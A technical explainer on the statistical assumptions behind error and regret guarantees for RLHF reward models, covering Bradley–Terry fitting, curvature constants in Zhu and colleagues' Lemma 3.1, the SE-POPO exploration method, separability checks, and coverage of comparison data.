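# Assumptions behind estimation guarantees for reward models: how to check them, how to weaken them, and what happens when the preference model is wrong

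## Reward models and what an estimation guarantee promises

A reward model is a function that scores responses to a prompt. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting large language models to human preferences. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This last stage relies on the reward model's scores instead of new human judgements, so errors in the reward model can directly affect the finished system's behaviour.

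Researchers use statistical theory to try to bound those errors. Each theorem guarantees, under certain assumptions, that with probability at least 1 − δ the error after n comparisons is at most some quantity that shrinks as n grows. How useful a theorem is depends on its assumptions and on which error it bounds.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred the second answer. The rater gave no score, and another rater might have chosen differently, so the natural quantity to study is the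 win probability, which is the probability that a randomly drawn judgement favours one given response over another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this probability as the basic object, because comparison data determine it whether or not the judgements come from an underlying score.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the score. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model's assumption is

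P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The link function here is the logistic function σ, which turns a reward difference into a win probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Thurstone's 1927 model instead uses the cumulative normal distribution, under which a gap of 1 gives 0.84. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, Lambert (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and notes that most preference tuning still uses it.

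Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable. For a single pair, a simple formula gives the best-fitting gap. If 73 of 100 judgements favour y, the gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. With many pairs and a shared reward function there is no such formula, so a computer minimises the average of −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). The loss for one comparison is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Liu and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences. In practice the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

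### What comparisons cannot fix

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 2 produce the same win probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two pairs. The constant added to the rewards can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Scores of 8 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore do not show that the first response was better.

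A theorem about "the error in the reward" therefore has to specify one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards of all responses to a prompt to sum to zero, and imposes the same condition on the estimate. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses linear rewards and requires the weights to sum to zero, which is equivalent when there is one prompt and each response has its own weight. Adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change which response is best, so the normalisation does not affect the choice of response.

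The unit of reward is a convention. Under the logistic link, a reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, but Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that one may divide all rewards by a "temperature", which they set to 1. If the temperature is unknown, comparisons determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. The scale of a fitted reward therefore comes from the assumed link, and a noisier group of raters with the same values would yield smaller gaps.

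### Three errors a theorem may bound

Maximum likelihood acts most directly on the error in win probabilities. The usual measure of this error is the squared difference between the fitted and true win probabilities, averaged over the kinds of pairs in the data. A closely related measure is the shortfall in expected log-likelihood. The error is meaningful even if there is no true reward.

The error in rewards compares the fitted reward with the true one after normalisation. What a guarantee promises depends on how this error is measured. Zhu and colleagues weight the error by the data, so a direction in feature space that no comparison probed adds nothing to it. Luo and colleagues sum the squared error over all responses and average over prompts, which gives a stronger guarantee but needs a stronger assumption about the data. Accurate win probabilities alone imply neither guarantee. Reward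 gaps of 5 and 6 correspond to win probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, so an estimate can be nearly perfect on the probability scale and off by a full unit in reward.

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the fitted reward instead of the true one. In its simplest form, a policy (a rule for choosing responses) picks the top-scoring response to each prompt, and regret is the average of

r(x, truly best response) − r(x, response with the highest fitted score).

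Regret can be zero even when the estimated rewards are badly wrong, as long as the best response still has the highest estimate. It is more worrying that regret can stay large while the data-weighted reward error goes to zero. Zhu and colleagues construct such a problem with four responses, where the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward estimate has expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same problem, the regret of a pessimistic variant, which lowers the estimates for responses that the data barely cover, falls like 1/√n.

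Some papers define regret differently. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the reward a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, usually the language model before RLHF. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Regret is then the loss on this penalised objective. A bound on this regret is not directly comparable with a bound on the reward lost by picking the top response.

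### Slow and fast rates

An error that shrinks like 1/√n has a slow rate, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. An error that shrinks like 1/n, or close to it, has a fast rate, and halving it takes about twice as many. Suppose 1,000 comparisons leave a regret of 0.1. At the slow rate, reducing it to 0.05 takes 4,000 comparisons and reducing it to 0.01 takes 100,000. At the fast rate, the figures are 2,000 and 10,000.

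Many theorems bound a squared error, so their rates are easy to misread. When the reward class (the set of reward functions the estimator may choose from) is finite and contains the true reward, the mean squared error in win probabilities shrinks like 1/n. The typical error in a win probability therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times the data. The argument that Luo and colleagues use for neural networks guarantees only that the likelihood shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithms, even when the network can represent the true reward exactly. The typical error in a win probability then shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times the data.

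When the other assumptions allow a conversion to reward error, the exponents stay the same. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/√n, so the squared error shrinks at the fast rate, 1/n. Without a linear form, the rate can be much slower. In the bound of Luo and colleagues, the squared reward error shrinks like n^(−β/(d+2β)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the input and β measures the smoothness of the true reward. With d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound on the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons.

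The labels "slow" and "fast" matter most for regret. Zhu and colleagues prove a slow upper bound, of order 1/√n, on the regret of their pessimistic policy. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on 1/√n by more than a constant factor over the family of problems they consider. Wu and colleagues need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε², to reach a penalised regret of ε. Their rate is faster because the KL penalty makes regret proportional to the square of the reward error, so a reward error of 1/√n becomes a regret of 1/n. The rewards are no easier to learn. The margin condition, which bounds how often the best response is nearly tied with another, can also make regret fall faster than reward error.

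When the system collects comparisons as it goes, authors usually add up the regret over T rounds. Regret of 1/√t in round t adds up to roughly √T, and the faster rate of 1/t adds up to roughly log T. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves a bound of the faster kind under the Bradley–Terry model. For a class of N reward functions, the bound grows like log T · log(NT/δ). It removes the eluder dimension, a measure of the reward class's complexity, which is a factor in the earlier bound of Wu and colleagues.

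A rate does not include the constant in front, which can be enormous. The number of comparisons required by the fixed-data theorem of Wu and colleagues contains the factor η·e^(2η), where a larger η means a weaker KL penalty. Raising η from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by almost 15,000 without changing the rate.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

Five assumptions carry most of the weight in these proofs.

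| Assumption | What it requires | Step of the proof it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rewards | Rewards stay within a fixed range | Keeps the curvature constant above zero, which turns errors in win probability into errors in reward |
| Coverage | The compared pairs carry information about the responses the final policy will choose | Carries the error bound from the compared pairs over to those responses |
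| Margin condition | The best response is rarely almost tied with another | Turns a given reward error into a smaller regret |
| Realizable reward class | The class contains the true reward | Removes approximation error and leaves only sampling error |
| Known link function | Win probabilities follow from reward differences through the assumed function | Makes the true reward a maximiser of the expected log-likelihood |

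The three main papers above make different assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume no margin condition and get the slow rate. Wu and colleagues also assume no margin condition, but get the fast rate from the KL penalty; they assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite, realizable class. Luo and colleagues assume a margin condition but relax realizability, requiring only that the true reward be smooth, which adds an approximation term to their guarantee. Their theory also allows links other than the logistic one, but the analyst still has to know which link is right.

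### Two ways for the model to be wrong

A preference model is misspecified when none of its members reproduces the true win probabilities. The model combines a reward class with an assumption about how people choose. Either part can be wrong, and the remedy depends on which one is.

The reward class can leave out the true reward even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, raters may value brevity in answers to casual questions and detail in answers to technical ones, while the class contains only weighted sums of features that include length but nothing about the kind of question. A richer class would fix this. Luo and colleagues split the likelihood shortfall into an approximation error of this kind, which comes from the limits of the network, and a stochastic error, which comes from having finitely many comparisons. A larger network reduces the approximation error but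 increases their bound on the stochastic error.

A wrong model of human choice is harder to fix. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, each preference has log-odds of about 1, so A must beat C with log-odds of about 2, or probability 0.88. If raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no reward function can fit all three probabilities, however large the network. Pukdee and colleagues show that a reward function fits if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of their numbers. Human judgements may not meet this condition. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a label as a message that a rater sends after gathering limited information, and finds that the resulting log-odds need not come from any scalar reward.

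Sometimes a true reward exists and only the link is wrong. Small errors in probability can then accompany much larger errors in reward. Suppose raters follow Thurstone's model and the true reward gaps are 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C. Then A beats C with probability 0.977. A logistic model that matches the A-B and B-C probabilities predicts 0.966 for A against C, but it assigns gaps of about 1.7 instead of 1 to the first two pairs.

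More data does not fix either failure. As the number of comparisons grows, maximum likelihood approaches the pseudo-true reward, the member of the class whose win probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence over the compared pairs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the reward error in a related problem, where the learner has only approximate beliefs about a hidden state. The bound has a statistical term, a mismatch term and a regularisation term, and more comparisons directly reduce only the statistical term. If ε bounds the error in the beliefs, the statistical term falls to the scale of the mismatch after a number of comparisons of order 1/ε, up to logarithms and problem-dependent constants. Beyond that point, more comparisons reduce the error little unless the beliefs also improve.

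## Bounded rewards and the curvature of the likelihood

Most proofs assume bounded rewards because the same error in win probability can correspond to a larger error in reward when the reward gap is larger. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues (2023), which covers linear rewards, is a good starting point because its proof is short and it is easy to see there how large rewards weaken the guarantee.

### The bound for linear rewards, step by step

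The reward of a response is θ·φ, where φ is a known vector of d features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. Feature vectors have length at most L and the true weights θ* have length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. For comparison i, let u_i be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. The true reward gap is then θ*·u_i. The estimate θ̂ minimises the average negative log-likelihood ℓ(θ) over all weight vectors of length at most B. The lemma bounds ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ in the norm given by the data covariance matrix, which equals the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the compared pairs.

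The first step is to bound the gradient of ℓ at the true weights. Each comparison contributes its u_i times a noise term, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the true win probability. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the noise terms have mean zero. They are also independent and at most 1 in size, so they largely cancel. A standard concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). This bound does not depend on the size of the rewards.

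It enters in the second step, through the curvature of ℓ. For one comparison with reward gap g, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is the slope of the logistic function:

σ′(g) = p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^(−g) + e^g), where p = σ(g).

The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and falls as the gap grows in either direction. If no gap can exceed G, the slope is always at least its value at G, which is the curvature constant γ. As a result, ℓ rises above its tangent at θ* by at least (γ/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

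The last step combines the two. Since θ̂ minimises ℓ, its loss is no higher than that of θ*, so the gradient term has to offset the rise due to curvature. The gradient term is at most the gradient's size times ‖θ̂ − θ*‖. Dividing through gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

with C a universal constant. The full statement has an extra term for directions in feature space that no comparison probed, and the term vanishes if the data determine all the weights. The regret bound for the pessimistic policy contains the same factor 1/γ.

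The lemma gives γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), so 1/γ² is about 26 at LB = 1 and about 22,600 at LB = 5. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ² and therefore grows roughly 870-fold. With ten features, δ = 0.05, a target error of 0.1 and C set to 1, the formula gives about 34,000 comparisons at LB = 1 and 29 million at LB = 5.

### LB or 2LB

The printed constant does not follow from the proof. Two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, so their difference can have length 2L and the reward gap can reach 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use this wider range in the proof, where γ is 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)). They give the same γ in Theorem 4.2, which covers rankings split into pairs, and their theorem for nonlinear rewards reduces to it in the linear case. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) also uses the wider range. It places features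 and weights in the unit ball, so LB = 1, lets the gap run from −2 to 2, and bounds the slope below by 0.1. For LB = 1, the constant with 2LB is 0.105, while the printed one is 0.197.

So the exponent in Lemma 3.1 looks like a misprint, and LB would be right only if L bounded the feature differences. Replacing LB with 2LB changes the numbers considerably. With 2LB, 1/γ² rises from about 91 at LB = 1 to about 485 million at LB = 5.

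### Where the exponential comes from

For small errors, the error in the reward gap is roughly the error in the win probability divided by the slope. At a win probability of 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, so an error of 0.005 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.5 in the gap. (The exact gaps are 4.18 at 0.985, 4.60 at 0.99 and 5.29 at 0.995.) At a win probability of 0.5, the same error shifts the gap by only 0.02. For a large gap g, the slope is close to e^(−g), so with the same probability error, each additional unit of gap multiplies the error in the gap by about e.

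This explains an exponential factor, but the factor in the lemma is still too pessimistic. For a single pair judged n times, the estimated gap has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 400 judgements at p = 0.5 and 10,100 at p = 0.99, a 25-fold increase. If the requirement were proportional to 1/γ², the increase would be nearly 640-fold.

The difference comes from the first step of the proof, which bounds every noise term by 1. A nearly unanimous pair has a flat likelihood, but its labels are also nearly noiseless, because their variance is p(1 − p), which equals the slope. The proof includes the full effect of the flat likelihood without using the lower noise to offset it.

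### Using local curvature instead of the worst case

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shows that results about logistic regression carry over to preference data when rewards are linear. Some of these results avoid the lemma's looseness by weighting each comparison by its own slope at the true reward. The weighted sum is the Fisher information, which measures how much information the labels give about each direction in weight space. When the error is measured with this weighting, its leading term is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with no factor of γ.

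There is one obstacle. The relevant curvature lies between the true weights and the estimate, and the slope could in principle collapse along the way. Self-concordance, a property of the logistic function, limits how fast that can happen. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) collects the inequalities that researchers use. The basic one is

σ′(a) ≤ σ′(b) · e^(|a − b|).

A second inequality is more useful when the estimate is still far off. The (suitably averaged) curvature between a true gap and an estimated one is at least σ′(true gap)/(2 + D), where D is the distance between the two gaps. If the estimate is off by 5, this lower bound is σ′(true gap) divided by 7 rather than by e^5 (about 148).

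To get back to the unweighted reward error, one still has to divide by the square root of the smallest slope. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed then grows like 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

| LB | Largest gap (2LB) | 1/γ² as printed in Lemma 3.1 | 1/γ² with 2LB | 1/γ with 2LB (local analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 26 | 91 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 91 | 3,200 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 490 | 164,000 | 405 |
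| 5 | 10 | 22,600 | 485 million | 22,000 |

The last column happens to be slightly below the printed one in every case. The printed lemma is therefore true up to its constant for large n, though the published proof does not establish it.

Even 1/γ is a worst case. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons that involve some feature are nearly even, with slope 0.25, and the rest are 99.9% certain, with slope 0.001. The average slope is then about 0.026. If all the pairs differ equally in that feature, the information about its weight, taken by itself, is about 26 times the amount calculated from the smallest slope.

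The guarantees still depend partly on the curvature constant. Much of this theory comes from work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees noisy feedback. Older bandit bounds multiply the main term of the regret by 1/γ, as *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit* (2020) explains, whereas local analysis confines this factor to terms that shrink faster. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) removes the direct factor from the width of the confidence interval, but the interval is valid only after a minimum number of observations, and guaranteeing that minimum can still introduce a dependence on the worst-case slope. In *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025), the learner first explores until its remaining candidates for the true parameter differ by at most 1 in their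 predictions, which takes time proportional to 1/γ. Large rewards thus increase the data needed at the start, while the later rate depends on the typical slope.

### Choosing better comparisons: SE-POPO

Local analysis uses the available pairs as well as possible, but it cannot help much if every pair is one-sided. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 5, 6 and 0. Against C, A wins 99.3% of the time and B wins 99.8%. Separating A from B by two standard errors through comparisons with C takes about 4,000 judgements, 2,000 for each. Comparing A with B directly, where B wins 73% of the time, takes about 15.

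In online RLHF, where raters label new responses as training proceeds, the developer can choose which pairs to compare. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use that choice. Earlier analyses bounded regret by the error in rewards, which they bounded by dividing the error in win probabilities by the slope. This introduces a factor of about e^R, where R is the largest possible reward gap. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem lies partly in the algorithms. Several of them draw one response from the current policy and the other from the initial model. Once the policy is much better than the initial model, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer help to improve it.

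*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which an earlier exploration method fails for about exp(R/β) rounds, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The mechanism is different. The updated policy gives the response that the method needs to try a probability of at most exp(−R/β), so that response probably never appears. Both problems are reasons to doubt that a sharper proof alone would remove the exponential from these methods.

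The algorithm of Chen and colleagues is called SE-POPO. It rests on a lemma about three responses to one prompt: the best response y*, the policy's response y, and a comparison response y′. If y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The shortfall in reward is therefore at most the shortfall in win probability against y′ times a factor proportional to R. This bound can fail without the condition on y′. With R = 10, the lemma's factor is 200. If y′ scores 0, y scores 9 and y* scores 10, the condition does not hold, and a reward shortfall of 1 produces a difference in win probability of only 0.00008, a ratio of nearly 13,000.

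The remaining task is to find a comparison policy good enough for the condition to hold. SE-POPO does this in about R stages:

1. In the first stage the comparison policy is the initial model.
2. In each round of a stage, the current policy supplies one response, the comparison policy supplies the other, and a rater labels the pair.
3. The algorithm refits the policy by maximising the log-likelihood plus a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the comparison policy. Older methods gave the bonus for a high predicted reward.
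4. After T rounds, an equal mixture of the stage's policies becomes the next comparison policy.

Even a weak comparison policy allows progress, because if the best response almost always beats it, a policy that beats it nearly as often must be better than it by some constant amount. The comparison policy's reward rises by about one unit per stage, so after roughly R stages it is within 1 of the best response's reward on most prompts. The lemma then applies to the final stage.

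Achieving a regret of ε with a class of N reward functions requires a total number of comparisons of order d·R⁷·log(N/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. A factor of e^R in regret becomes a factor of e^(2R) in comparisons. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6, which corresponds to win probabilities above 99.8%. The improvement therefore applies to problems with very lopsided preferences, such as questions with one correct answer.

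The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, the KL penalty is weak, and the best policy is not too far from the initial model. The main version also requires win probabilities to be linear in d fixed features of the prompt and the two responses. Win probabilities from a linear reward and a logistic link generally lack this form, so d is not the same quantity as in Lemma 3.1. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a more general complexity measure. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats bonuses based on win probability as a separate line of work.

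The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using an existing reward model in place of human raters. They compared SE-POPO with iterative DPO (direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model) and with XPO, which adds a reward-based exploration bonus to DPO. On held-out prompts, the final win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, in the same order. The implementation left out part of the bonus because sampling new responses during training was too slow. The comparisons do not vary the reward scale, so they do not test whether the dependence on R is polynomial.

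A smaller experiment bears more directly on the mechanism. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of the two from the initial model (mixed pairs). Win rates over the initial model were almost equal after two rounds (87.0% and 86.8%) and still close after three (91.2% and 89.4%), but average rewards differed more. In the table, mixed pairs have the higher reward after round three, −0.02 against −2.63. This contradicts the accompanying text and the DPO scores elsewhere in the paper, so the two entries are probably swapped. If they are, mixed pairs produced a policy that beat the initial model reliably but improved much less in reward, as expected from the flat slope.

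### What the data can show about the bound

Developers can check L because they can compute the feature vector of any response. B is harder to check because it bounds the true weights, which are unknown. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) assumes that every reward has a finite, known bound, which is a common assumption.

Repeated judgements of the same pair can refute such a bound. Wu and colleagues place all rewards between 0 and 1, so under the logistic link no response can win more than 73% of the time. If raters split 90 to 10 on a pair, that is strong evidence against the bound. The developer could rescale the rewards to fit the range, but that changes the link's temperature and therefore the constants in the theorem.

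Confirming a bound is much harder. If 98 of 100 judgements favour one response, a 95% confidence interval for the win probability runs from about 0.930 to 0.998, which corresponds to a reward gap between 2.6 and 6.0. The slope at a gap of 2.6 is about 27 times the slope at 6.0. If all 100 judgements agree, the gap is probably above 3, but the data give no upper limit. When each pair has only one label, even bounds this loose require a model that pools information across pairs.

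The scale of the fitted rewards is also worth checking. Large fitted gaps may reflect clear preferences or overfitting, and held-out comparisons help to tell these apart. Among pairs with a predicted win probability of 0.99, about one in a hundred should go the other way. This check is less informative for the largest gaps, which matter most. A gap of 6 implies one upset in about 400 comparisons and a gap of 8 implies one in about 3,000, so a few hundred held-out pairs cannot distinguish them.

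In the extreme case the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison. Doubling those weights widens every gap and raises the likelihood, so unconstrained maximum likelihood diverges. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) states that, in general, the estimate exists if and only if no hyperplane separates the two kinds of outcome. A linear program can check this for linear rewards. A neural reward model that ranks every training pair correctly has the same problem, since multiplying its scores by 2 lowers the training loss.

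Strong preferences make separation more likely, because the labels then almost always match the sign of the true gap. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) points out that a stronger signal can therefore make the estimator worse. The 2020 paper describes a sharp threshold for separation when there are many features and many observations, which depends on the number of features relative to observations and on the signal strength. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) adds that in logistic regression, a sample large enough for the estimate to exist is also large enough for a shortfall in expected log-likelihood of order d/n, which it describes as an exception among such models. Separable data are therefore a sign that the sample is still too small for the usual rates.

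A bound imposed in training hides this warning. If the weights have length at most B, maximum likelihood always returns a finite estimate, but on separable data B determines how large the fitted rewards are. Weight decay, clipping and early stopping have a similar effect. A small fitted reward therefore doesn't show that the true reward is small. If the true gap for a pair is 6 and the developer caps gaps at 2, the fitted gap can't exceed 2 no matter how many comparisons are collected. The predicted win probability then never exceeds 0.88, although the true probability is 0.998.

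The proof of Lemma 3.1 breaks at its last step in this case. That step needs the loss of θ̂ to be no higher than that of θ*, and minimisation guarantees this only if θ* is among the permitted weights. Raising B makes that more plausible but reduces γ. A developer can refit with a larger B and check whether the fitted gaps and the held-out likelihood change, which would mean the old bound was too tight. If nothing changes, there is no evidence of larger gaps among the compared pairs, but the final policy may still choose responses with rewards well outside the range of those pairs.

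## Coverage of the comparison data

Lemma 3.1 bounds the error in reward gaps only over the pairs that raters compared, but the final policy may choose quite different responses. Whether the bound also applies to those responses depends on how well the comparison data covers them.

### The covariance matrix and the comparison graph

As before, let u_i be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i. The data covariance matrix is

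Σ = (1/n) · (u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_n u_nᵀ).

If the fitted weights are off by a vector w, Lemma 3.1 bounds the squared error wᵀΣw, which can be zero even when w is large. For example, if raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, the likelihood depends only on r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D). Adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D changes neither difference, so the likelihood stays the same, but C may then outrank A. Even unlimited data of this kind would determine both win probabilities but not whether A is better than C.

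When there is one prompt and each response has its own weight, Σ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The graph has a point for each response and a line for each compared pair. In the matrix, the diagonal entry for A is the share of comparisons that involve A, and the entry for A and B is minus the share that compare those two. If w_A is the error in A's reward, then

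wᵀΣw = sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) · (w_A − w_B)².

An equal error w in every reward makes wᵀΣw zero, but the normalisation rules that out. The relevant eigenvalue is therefore the second-smallest, λ₂, known as the spectral gap. It is the smallest value of wᵀΣw among errors that sum to zero and have length 1, and it is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

With four responses and equally many comparisons of all six pairs, λ₂ is 0.67. If raters compare only A with B, B with C and C with D, it is 0.20. The difference grows quickly with the number of responses:

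| Pairs that raters compare equally often | λ₂, 4 responses | λ₂, 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.67 | 0.105 |
| One response with each of the others (star) | 0.33 | 0.053 |
| Neighbours in a closed ring | 0.50 | 0.0049 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 0.20 | 0.0013 |

Luo and colleagues assume that λ₂ exceeds some positive constant. Their bound on the squared reward error divides by that constant because the likelihood shortfall controls wᵀΣw, which is at least λ₂ times the squared length of w. Going from all six pairs to the chain therefore multiplies the bound by 3.4. If the squared error shrinks like 1/n, as it does for linear rewards, offsetting this increase takes 3.4 times as many comparisons. The neural-network bound with d = 10 and β = 2 shrinks like n^(−1/7), so offsetting the same increase takes about 5,400 times as many.

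The spectral gap describes the worst direction, so it can understate how precisely a particular pair is estimated. If all slopes are about equal, the chain measures the difference between A and B as well as the full design does with the same total number of comparisons. The chain is less precise only for pairs that are further apart along it. Its estimate for A against D has three times the variance, because it adds up three independent errors.

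Another problem is that Luo and colleagues' matrix pools comparisons over all prompts, which is enough only if the choice of pair does not depend on the prompt. Suppose raters compare A with B on half of the prompts and B with C on the other half. The pooled graph is connected, but on any single prompt one of the three rewards is undetermined unless the reward class relates rewards across prompts. Language-model data are closer to this case, since each prompt usually has a few responses of its own.

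### A problem on which the greedy policy fails

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives the example, mentioned in the first section, of a greedy policy whose regret never falls. The example has one prompt, four responses and three features.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ₁ + θ₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | θ₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
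| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ₂ |

Raters compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ once. The best response, a₄, never appears. The outcomes of the n − 1 comparisons depend only on θ₂ and give a good estimate of it when n is large. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about θ₁. With probability 0.27, the rater prefers a₂ even though a₃ has the higher reward, and maximum likelihood then typically makes θ₁ positive. A positive θ₁ puts a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.0 in reward.

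Zhu and colleagues multiply 0.26 by 0.5 to allow for noise in the other comparisons, and conclude that the expected regret is above 0.1. They assume at this step that n is above 500, although the theorem covers every n above 1. For smaller n, the limit on the length of the weight vector occasionally stops θ₁ from becoming positive, but too rarely to bring the expected regret below 0.1.

The regret never falls, because the number of a₂–a₃ comparisons stays at one however large n becomes. If even 1% of the comparisons went to that pair, θ₁ would converge to −1 and the greedy policy would eventually choose a₄. The theorem therefore shows that the total number of comparisons can be a very poor predictor of the regret, not that maximum likelihood fails under a fixed sampling scheme with positive coverage. Luo and colleagues give a similar example, in which raters compare a₃ with a₄ only once and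 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to n. Their bound on the reward error then gets worse as data accumulate, even though the likelihood shortfall stays under control.

### Pessimism and the coverage of one policy

A pessimistic method ranks policies by a lower confidence bound on their reward. Zhu and colleagues keep every weight vector within a radius f of the maximum-likelihood estimate, where f is the error bound from Lemma 3.1, and value each policy by the least favourable vector in that set. For linear rewards, this gives

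pessimistic value of π = m·θ̂ − f · √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m),

where m is the average of φ(x, π(x)) over prompts, minus a fixed reference vector v. (If Σ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.) The square root is the coverage coefficient of π.

In the four-response problem, if v is the feature vector of a₃, which is zero, the coefficient is about 1 for a₄ and about √n for a₁ and a₂. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ goes to zero while the penalties on a₁ and a₂ stay roughly constant. Until n is large enough, the method may pick a₃, because the reference response has no penalty, but the loss from doing so is only 0.1. Coverage is a property of directions in feature space, so a response can be covered without appearing in the data. No rater saw a₄, but it is well covered because it differs from a₃ in the same feature, and by the same amount, as a₁ differs from a₂.

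The proof of the general result, Theorem 3.2, is short. With probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the confidence set, so no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value (both measured relative to v). The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, which is therefore at least that of the best policy. It follows that the regret is at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy:

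regret ≤ 2f · (coverage coefficient of the best policy).

The bound does not depend on uncertainty about any other policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), which treats learning from fixed datasets in general, describes this as relaxing coverage of all policies to coverage of a single one. A greedy policy lacks this protection, since it may choose a response precisely because its estimated reward is too high. The same bound holds for any policy the developer might want to match, not only the best one, with that policy's coefficient. If the data do not cover the best policy, the method still competes with the policies they do cover.

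The reference vector v is needed because comparisons only reveal differences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the first feature cancels in every comparison. With v = 0, the coefficient grows without limit as the added multiple of the identity shrinks, but with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

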